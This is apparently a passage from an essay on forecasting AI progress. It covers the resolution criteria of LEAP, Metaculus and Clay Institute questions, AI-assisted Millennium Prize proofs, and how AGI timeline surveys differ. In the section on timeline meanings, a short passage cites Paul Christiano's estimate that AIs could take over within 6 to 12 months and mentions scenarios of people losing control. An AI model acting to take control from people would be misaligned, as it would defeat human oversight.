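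Physicists also need to find the right simplification, which *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes as harder than the calculation that follows. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the strange behaviour of electrons in thin layers at very low temperatures and in strong magnetic fields. No computer could have directly calculated the behaviour of so many interacting electrons, so he guessed a formula with the right symmetry. It implied that the electrons together behave like particles with a third of an electron's charge, and experimenters later observed such charges. Nobody has reported an AI system making a guess like this. If one did and experiments confirmed it, that would be strong evidence of transformational creativity.

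In biology, the data may also leave out the concept that matters. Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in 1849. Farr believed that bad air caused the disease, and found that deaths fell steadily with height above the Thames. The pattern was real, but it arose because people in low-lying districts lived closer to contaminated water. An AI system trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak well, but it couldn't have found the microbe responsible, because the records contained nothing about microbes.

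A modern system could ask for new measurements, as Albert did in ARIA's invented worlds, so Djajadikerta's argument applies mainly to systems that learn from fixed data. But real experiments on cells take weeks or months, and a drug trial can take years, so evidence that a new biological concept is useful will arrive much later than a Lean check. AI may also draw scientists towards well-studied questions. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but together covered a range of topics about 5% smaller.

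### The results since August

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), an August survey of AI discoveries, treats AI as a significant participant in research but leaves open whether it is causing a paradigm shift in how science is organised. The strongest results have come out since then, so whether any of them changed a field's concepts needs a fresh assessment. The table below includes the two proofs about VP and VNP that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered in December. They concern the permanent, which is defined almost like the determinant of a matrix but is far harder to compute.

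It also includes the most surprising item on DeepMind's list, candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, even the best algorithm for a basic kind of logic puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size.

| Result | Who posed the question | Was the answer expected? | Effect on concepts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, breakdown with a force | Clay Institute, 2000 | Opinions differed | None known; used a published strategy |
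| Yang–Mills, existence | Clay Institute, 2000 | Yes | None known, but new activity in a dormant area |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Yes | Possibly a new tool, the chain of theta lifts |
| VP and VNP differ | Leslie Valiant, 1979 | Yes | None known |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, candidate refutations | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | No | Would remove the basis for many other results |

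People had posed all of these questions before. In three of the five cases, most experts already believed the answer, so the proof gave them little reason to change their minds about anything else. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be different, because computer scientists have used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithms. They would have to reopen all those questions, but they would still ask them in the same terms, so the refutation would greatly change what they believe while barely changing the concepts they use.

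As of early December 2026, no AI discovery has met the test for a paradigm-level discovery. But the Navier–Stokes proof is three months old and the Riemann proof two weeks old, while Galois's groups took about four decades to reach a standard textbook. Even if one of these proofs contained an idea as important as his, it would probably not have met the test yet.

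## Writing a forecast question that can be settled

Two people can settle a forecast only if they agreed beforehand on what would count as yes or no. The written rules for this are called resolution criteria, and they can matter more to the result than the events do. By most people's understanding, AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in the autumn of 2026, but a prominent forecast question about whether AI would solve one by the end of 2027 is on track to resolve as no.

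### LEAP's Millennium Prize question

The question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated since June 2025. Its participants are experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments). The institute asked them how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

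An appendix to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full rules. The answer is yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians from the problem's field agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". If the Clay Institute makes no credible report, the answer is no.

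The five mathematicians would find it hard to judge the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were pursuing the same strategy with other AI models, so they might have found a proof without OpenAI's agents, though not without any AI. Under the rule, "without the AI" could mean either. The rule also has no time limit, so a mathematician who thinks people would have found a proof alone by 2100 could vote against. So could one who thinks the original part was the strategy, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had published earlier.

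Any panel vote adds some randomness to the outcome. If each of the five panelists has a 60% chance of agreeing and they vote independently, at least three will agree 68% of the time. A forecaster who is certain that the Clay Institute will accept an AI-assisted proof should therefore give a probability well below 100%.

The panellists read the wording differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that those who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful speed-up of joint work by people and AI as substantial help. Those who gave low ones read it more strictly, and one of them pointed to the condition that people could not have done it alone. Some of the disagreement between their forecasts therefore comes from how they interpreted the question rather than from their views on AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster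 Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote the LEAP report, warns that a badly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

### The Clay Institute's two-year wait

LEAP relied on the Clay Mathematics Institute, so it also adopted the institute's rules. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets four conditions for a prize.

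1. A qualifying outlet has published the solution. This normally means a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
4. The solution answers the questions in the problem's official description.

The Clay Institute judges at its sole discretion whether the last two conditions are met. It then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine the solution in detail. It doesn't accept submissions, explain its decisions or respond to requests to recognise a solution. Its deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years.

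The question can resolve yes only two years after a journal publishes the solution, so a yes by 31 December 2027 required publication by the end of 2025. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 and Alpöge released the Riemann proof in November. Neither can make the 2027 question resolve yes, because even if a qualifying outlet had published each on the day of its release, the two years would end in September and November 2028. Mayland noticed the two-year rule in advance and gave a yes by the end of 2027 a probability of 2%, while the median expert gave 10%.

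LEAP's criteria leave a loophole because they mention a report that a solution "has been found", not the award of a prize. If the Clay Institute published a news item in 2027 calling the Riemann hypothesis proved, a forecaster could argue that it met the criteria. Mayland reads the criteria as requiring publication, the two-year wait and general acceptance. Such a news item is also unlikely, because the Clay Institute refuses to comment on the status of solutions. But a sentence saying "the date of the prize announcement counts" would have removed the doubt.

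The 2030 question is still open. A yes requires publication by the end of 2028, followed by a prompt decision. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem with a completed award, Mayland counts seven years between publication and the Clay Institute's announcement. With the same delay, the proofs of 2026 could not produce a yes before late 2033, which is too late for the 2030 question but in time for the 2040 one.

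No journal has to publish these proofs, either. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. That alone doesn't stop the question from resolving yes, because nobody can apply for the prize. But if OpenAI never sent the paper to a journal, the two-year wait might never start. The Clay Institute can relax its publishing requirements when experts tell it that a solution is likely to be correct, and a proof checked in Lean is a strong candidate for this exception. It can also change any of its rules, including the two-year wait.

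The fourth condition settles whether a proof that relies on an outside force counts as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Scientific American judges that the proof solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but not as many experts imagine it. The rules follow the official description, which allows such a force. If the question had said only "solve the Navier–Stokes problem", both sides would have had a reasonable case.

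### Independent AI and a journal

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has a similar question. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns the date when an AI system does this for a Millennium Prize Problem and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the result. The title doesn't mention the Clay Institute or a two-year wait. If a journal published such a proof in 2027, this question might resolve yes that year, while LEAP's resolved no.

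On the other hand, assistance isn't enough, because the AI has to operate "independently". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. OpenAI says its researchers wrote none of the mathematics but steered the agents. The Riemann proof fits "independently" even less well, since Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting. Both proofs could therefore satisfy LEAP's criteria by 2040 without ever satisfying these.

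The words "determine the undecidability" allow another way to resolve yes, which is a proof that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute a statement. The Clay Institute's rules don't mention such a proof, so it could count on Metaculus but leave the answer to LEAP's question unclear.

The weak point of an older question on the same site, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), is the word "next". Suppose an AI system releases a proof in March, mathematicians working without AI release a proof of a different problem in April, and a journal publishes the April proof first. The answer then depends on whether the release date or the publication date counts.

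### Letting a panel decide later

No outside body awards a prize for AGI, so LEAP lets its own panel decide whether AGI exists. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panellists will agree before 2100 that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this question as a commercially available system that meets two conditions.

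- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

These conditions are unusually specific. "Commercially available" excludes unreleased systems such as the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and "every" means that failure in a single occupation resolves the question as no. But a footnote in the same announcement describes the threshold as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. A reader who sees only the footnote will think the forecasts are about a stronger system.

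The panel's vote settles the question, so panellists don't have to apply the definition strictly. A majority might agree that AGI exists even though the best system still fails at one obscure occupation, or refuse to agree because robots are clumsy. Few of today's panellists will be alive in 2100, so the answer may also depend on how the Forecasting Research Institute replaces them.

Voting has advantages, though. People in 2045 can examine the system itself, while nobody in 2026 can list every way a 2045 system might pass a written test and still disappoint. The Forecasting Research Institute can also score forecasts against a vote. By contrast, when it asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of electricity or agriculture, it said it would never settle the question because it was too subjective, and offered prizes for the best reasoning instead.

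LEAP used the voting method for its best-known question too. It described three worlds at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid world, AI can compete with and surpass the best human minds, and artificial researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. LEAP then asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each world as the best match. In December 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will put the choice to the panel, or to a similar one of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists.

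Each description combines many abilities that may not arrive together. In the slow world, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems, which is already untrue of mathematics. In the rapid world, robots wash dishes and fix plumbing in any home on Earth. If AI systems are widely doing the work of mathematicians in 2030 but robots still can't fix plumbing, a panellist will have to decide which matters more.

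### A share of votes is not a probability

The first version of the LEAP report said the average expert gave the rapid world a 23% chance. In November 2025 critics pointed out that LEAP had asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid", not how likely they thought it was.

Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

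0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%

A second forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but he thinks 27.5% of the panel will vote "rapid" because they are easily impressed. Both forecasters answer 27.5%, so a reader can't tell from the answers that she gives rapid progress a one in four chance and he gives it none.

Her best answer also depends on the scoring. She should say 27.5% if the penalty is the square of the error, but 10%, the share she expects in three cases out of four, if the penalty is the size of the error. Probably few panellists worked this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question.

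The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report and its announcement by early December 2025. The corrected text says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP's panellists will choose the rapid world. It also says the chosen world is only the best match of the three, which critics had separately noted was missing. The new wording can't show which question each person had in mind, so the 23% is weak evidence about how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

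The report defended the format on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. A direct question about progress would then have no agreed answer, whereas anyone can count votes. This is a good reason to ask about the vote, but not to ask only about the vote. The critics proposed also asking panellists for their own probability, and then for the share of the panel they expect to agree in each case. That would take longer, but it would separate panellists' views about AI from their views about their colleagues.

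### A bet and a contract

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of human judges decides, and the loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice.

One task is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. Others include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, understanding a new film and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage needs only eight tasks to win, so a win in 2028 would not show that AI had made a paradigm-shifting discovery.

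The judges will also have to interpret the phrase, which appears to require a discovery that is both Nobel-caliber and paradigm-shifting. AlphaFold was Nobel-caliber but not paradigm-shifting. "Little or no human involvement" would raise the same arguments as the Riemann proof. The bet has just under 13 months left. The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is good evidence on the task about proofs, though "arbitrary" requires more than one success.

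Microsoft and OpenAI had far more at stake. Their partnership gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. Willison quotes an earlier report that tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for investors. An accountant could check that figure, but profits that large might come from a very good search engine rather than AGI.

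In October 2025 the two companies replaced this with human judgment. OpenAI said "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI it made. In principle, this removed the conflict of interest, because the company that stood to gain from the declaration no longer made the final decision. But the announcement didn't name the panel's members or define what they were to verify, which would have left the hardest disagreement until after the declaration.

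The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the two companies rewrote their agreement in April 2026 and dropped the AGI clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030. Both companies said the new terms were clearer and more predictable. They chose calendar dates even though they had a lot of money at stake and strong reasons to write a workable definition of AGI.

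### Three questions in place of one claim

The prediction that "ASI will surpass the human brain and make paradigm-level breakthroughs by 2035" has to be split into at least three questions, because no single source could settle all of it.

1. Will an AI system outperform teams of five specialists at 45 or more of 50 kinds of non-physical work by 31 December 2035?
2. Will an AI system find, by that date, an explanation in physics, chemistry or biology that specialists had sought for at least ten years?
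3. Will a discovery that an AI system makes by that date replace a basic concept of its field by the end of 2045?

The criteria also have to cover the ways a source can fail. LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, is a good example. If the benchmark's developer stops reporting scores, the Forecasting Research Institute will consult at least three outside experts. If the developer changes the old problems, the institute will try to commission a test on the original set. The institute can also adjust or reject a model's score if that model trained on the problems.

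| | 1. Ability | 2. Discovery | 3. Change of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Teams of five specialists using software from 2025 | Specialists who had published on the problem | People who made past discoveries, on two lists fixed in advance |
| Source | Public report of a trial by a body that sells no AI | Complete log, and replications by two separate groups in refereed journals | The five graduate textbooks most used at 50 named universities |
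| Last date for evidence | 31 December 2036 | 31 December 2038 | 31 December 2045 |
| Who settles disputes | Three testing experts, by majority | Five specialists who read the log, by majority | Fifteen specialists and historians, ten of whom must agree |
| If the evidence is missing | Cancelled | No | No |

For the first question, the author publishes the 50 kinds of work before anyone forecasts. The system wins a kind of work only if the whole plausible range for its lead is above 5 points out of 100. With 25 day-long tasks of each kind and specialists at $650 a day, the human side of the trial would cost about $4 million, so quite possibly nobody will pay for it. If nobody does, the question is cancelled, because the lack of a trial is little evidence about the system. This means the forecasts apply only if the trial is run. People are more likely to fund it if they expect the system to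 do well, so the forecasts will describe a world with stronger AI than the average one.

This version leaves out physical work and anything people can't grade reliably, such as treaties. It also compares the system with five specialists, far fewer than the tens of thousands in Google DeepMind's definition of ASI. A yes would show that a system is better than a small expert team at most desk work, which some forecasters would call AGI.

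The second question requires a review article from before the AI's result to list the problem as unsolved. The five specialists then check the log for any human message or document opened by the system that already contained the central idea. This rule is stricter than LEAP's, and the specialists can apply it without imagining what people would have done without AI. It excludes mathematics, results that a company keeps secret, and partnerships like the one between Alpöge and Claude. Its worst omission is answers to questions that nobody had asked. Few physicists before 1905 were looking for a reason to give up simultaneity, so special relativity might not have qualified.

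The third question, the only one about paradigms, requires at least three of the five textbooks to teach the new concept where earlier editions taught the old one. If people dispute this, the fifteen judges compare the discovery with a list of discoveries that replaced a concept, such as special relativity and plate tectonics, and a list of great discoveries that didn't, such as Neptune and the Higgs boson. The judges must also name the concept that was replaced.

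Ten years would have been long enough for special relativity, since Max von Laue published a textbook on it in 1911, but too short for Galois's groups. The third question also doesn't cover changes in a field's standards, such as a decision by mathematicians to accept proofs that no person has read. It doesn't require the AI to have worked alone, so a discovery that a physicist and an AI made together could count as a yes.

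## Reading the forecasts already made

Nobody has put these three questions to a panel of forecasters. The forecasts people quote are about other milestones, such as machines that can do every job, an AI that could replace the researchers at an AI company, or a prize for a mathematical proof. Their dates run from 2027 to 2116. Reading them all as estimates of when superintelligence will arrive makes forecasters seem to disagree more than they do.

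### LEAP's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public its Millennium Prize question in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by the end of 2027. The experts' median was 20.4% for 2030 and about 60% for 2040. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same, at 20.5%.

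Individual experts agreed much less than these medians suggest. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

LEAP's latest AGI forecast comes from a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used the previous section's definition of AGI, a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

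These years apply only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8, the chance that it does, gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A typical expert therefore gives AGI an even chance of existing by the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition that AGI arrives this century.

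LEAP's next two surveys covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits. The AGI figures predate the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, and some panel members may have changed their minds since then.

### The AI Futures Project

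The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes some of the shortest forecasts that come with detailed reasoning. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That was their single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. The group now forecasts three milestones:

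- An Automated Coder (AC) exists when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

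Only TED-AI resembles the definitions of superintelligence discussed earlier. A company could have a SAR that was hopeless at law or medicine.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all six authors expect a SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously expected a SAR sooner than the others did, but had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

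The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how fast research at Anthropic is speeding up. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has sped progress up to 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under Kokotajlo's version of their model. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

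| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend AI company staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
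| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software can improve itself without more hardware | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on recent trends at the same company. If Anthropic's progress slows for a year, those methods will all be wrong. Davidson's model also assumes that AI research can accelerate itself, which sceptics dispute. The February date comes from a small minority of the model's simulated futures, because the model had given such a large speed-up a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2 in May. They describe their analysis of why the model went wrong as highly preliminary.

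### Other short forecasts and company leaders

According to Croxton, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

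By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted. Anthropic gave the most specific date, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now a few months away. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, but wishes it were more precise and argues that it probably won't come true.

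### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers outside the companies have usually given later dates. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median respondent gave an even chance by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075, of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Thirteen years later, LEAP's experts gave a similar date for a much harder milestone, a system that beats nearly all professionals in every desk job.

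In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance that machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

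| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2012–13 | Most human jobs, at a typical person's level | 50% by 2040–2050 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, AI Impacts | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Heads of three AI companies | By April 2025 | AGI, each by their own definition | Within five years |
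| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 |
| LEAP's experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, six authors | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
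| The same | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | "Superhuman AI" | About 2028 |

### Why the dates are decades apart

In one survey, respondents put the date when machines can do every occupation 69 years after the date when they can do every task better and more cheaply. This is one of the largest gaps in the table. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2022 survey the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, a gap of 104 years.

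The order of the questions is a more likely cause of the gap than the one *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives, which is that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what is feasible, not whether employers adopt it, and the wording that VentureBeat quotes is about when an occupation becomes automatable. Before answering about occupations, people had to consider particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, which probably reminded them of difficult cases. If so, the 69-year gap reflects how people respond to questionnaires more than what they believe about AI.

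Forecasters also mean different things by "timelines". Mowshowitz lists six meanings, including the time until an AI system has a given ability, until it has some effect on the physical world, until people can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is about people losing control, so a reader can't compare it with a date for AGI without knowing how much time Christiano expects between the two.

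A survey's forecast date can shift by years depending on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 55% and the median is 40%, so the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving falls before 2040 if analysts use the average and after 2040 if they use the median.

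Cost conditions matter less than one might expect. A system that met LEAP's standard of ability but cost 100 times as much as human labour would have to become 20 times cheaper to qualify. If computing costs fell fourfold each year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, this would take just over two years.

The date of the survey matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute compared two sets of ratings that 264 experts and superforecasters gave, nine months apart, for AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On the scale they used, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both changes were modest and came before the autumn, whereas Sentinel moved its date by about three years in one step.

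It also matters who makes the forecasts. The experts who answered LEAP's Millennium question included 60 economists and 97 researchers from policy institutes, along with 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry. The AI Futures Project's six authors chose to work on fast AI progress, presumably because they already thought it likely. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have a financial interest in selling shares.

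### Automated research against historical rates

The deepest disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. Take three forecasters who agree that TED-AI is 20 years of work away at the pace of the early 2020s. The first thinks that this pace will continue and expects TED-AI at the end of 2046. The second thinks that progress is now twice as fast and will stay so, which means the end of 2036. The third thinks that progress is twice as fast and that its pace will go on doubling every year. The work done after t years is then

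2 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

and it reaches 20 after almost exactly three years, at the end of 2029. So they differ by 17 years without disagreeing about any AI system that exists today.

The third forecaster has to assume that nothing else holds research back. Even very fast artificial researchers need computers to run their experiments on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that research goals are often ambiguous, and that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has actually improved a model. It also describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. (This is presumably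 the superforecasters' figure, since the experts were already at 20%.)

Forecasters who doubt such acceleration tend to start from how often something has happened before, but the same record can support very different numbers. Mathematicians have solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the 25 years since the Clay Institute listed them, a rate of 4% a year. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution in any five years would be 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18%. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster quoted in the previous section, rejects this count because the problems are much older than the list, about 100 years old on average by his estimate. One solution in 700 problem-years across seven problems implies about a 4% chance that at least one of the remaining six will be solved within five years.

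LEAP's median of 20% for 2030 is close to the higher of these figures, which involves no AI. Many panellists may have reasoned differently and arrived at a similar number, but the 20% doesn't indicate that the panel expected AI to transform mathematics by 2030.

### How much disagreement remains

TED-AI and LEAP's AGI are similar enough to compare. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range gives TED-AI an even chance of arriving by the start of 2028. LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives at all, which is 22 years later. The gap would be wider if both definitions required the same ability, because TED-AI must beat top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat someone at the 90th percentile. Removing LEAP's cost condition might narrow the gap by two years. Updating the panel's answers to November might narrow it by three more, if the panellists' forecasts moved as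 far as Sentinel's did.

That leaves about 17 years. LEAP's requirement of every occupation and a majority vote could explain some of this, since the last few occupations may take much longer than the rest. I estimate roughly 10 to 20 years of real disagreement, mostly about whether research will accelerate itself.

Forecasts also differ widely among people who answered exactly the same question. LEAP's top and bottom quartiles on a Millennium Prize by 2040 are 81% (odds of about 4.3 to 1 in favour) and 30% (2.3 to 1 against), a tenfold difference in odds. Part of that difference comes from different readings of "substantially assist". Experts and superforecasters as groups are only three years apart on AGI, so choosing between the groups matters much less than choosing between individuals within them.

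### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored the first results of a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The median expert expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

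LEAP's own forecasts have had the same problem. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, panellists forecast the length of software tasks, in human expert time, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

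The errors were largest in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecast in the 2024 survey, which had more than 1,000 respondents, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the 2024 survey's median.

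Shortly before the Riemann proof in 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035. If they considered a proof equally likely in each year until it arrived, a median nine years away implies a chance of about 7% a year, or 0.6% a month. A forecaster with hundreds of open questions should expect a few surprises of that size. But this one followed several others in the same direction, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

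A few people made much better forecasts. Demis Hassabis said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and OpenAI solved one about 20 months later. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Todd notes that Gary Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders expected it slightly too early. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. One reason he gives, which applies to many benchmarks, is that people who see a score rise from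 2% to 4% expect 6% next, when it may double again if ability is growing at a steady rate.

Todd also calls his 7% chance of a Millennium solution by December 2027 "woefully off". It was a poor forecast of what AI would do. However, LEAP's question will almost certainly resolve to no because of the Clay Institute's two-year wait, so a 7% forecast would score very well.

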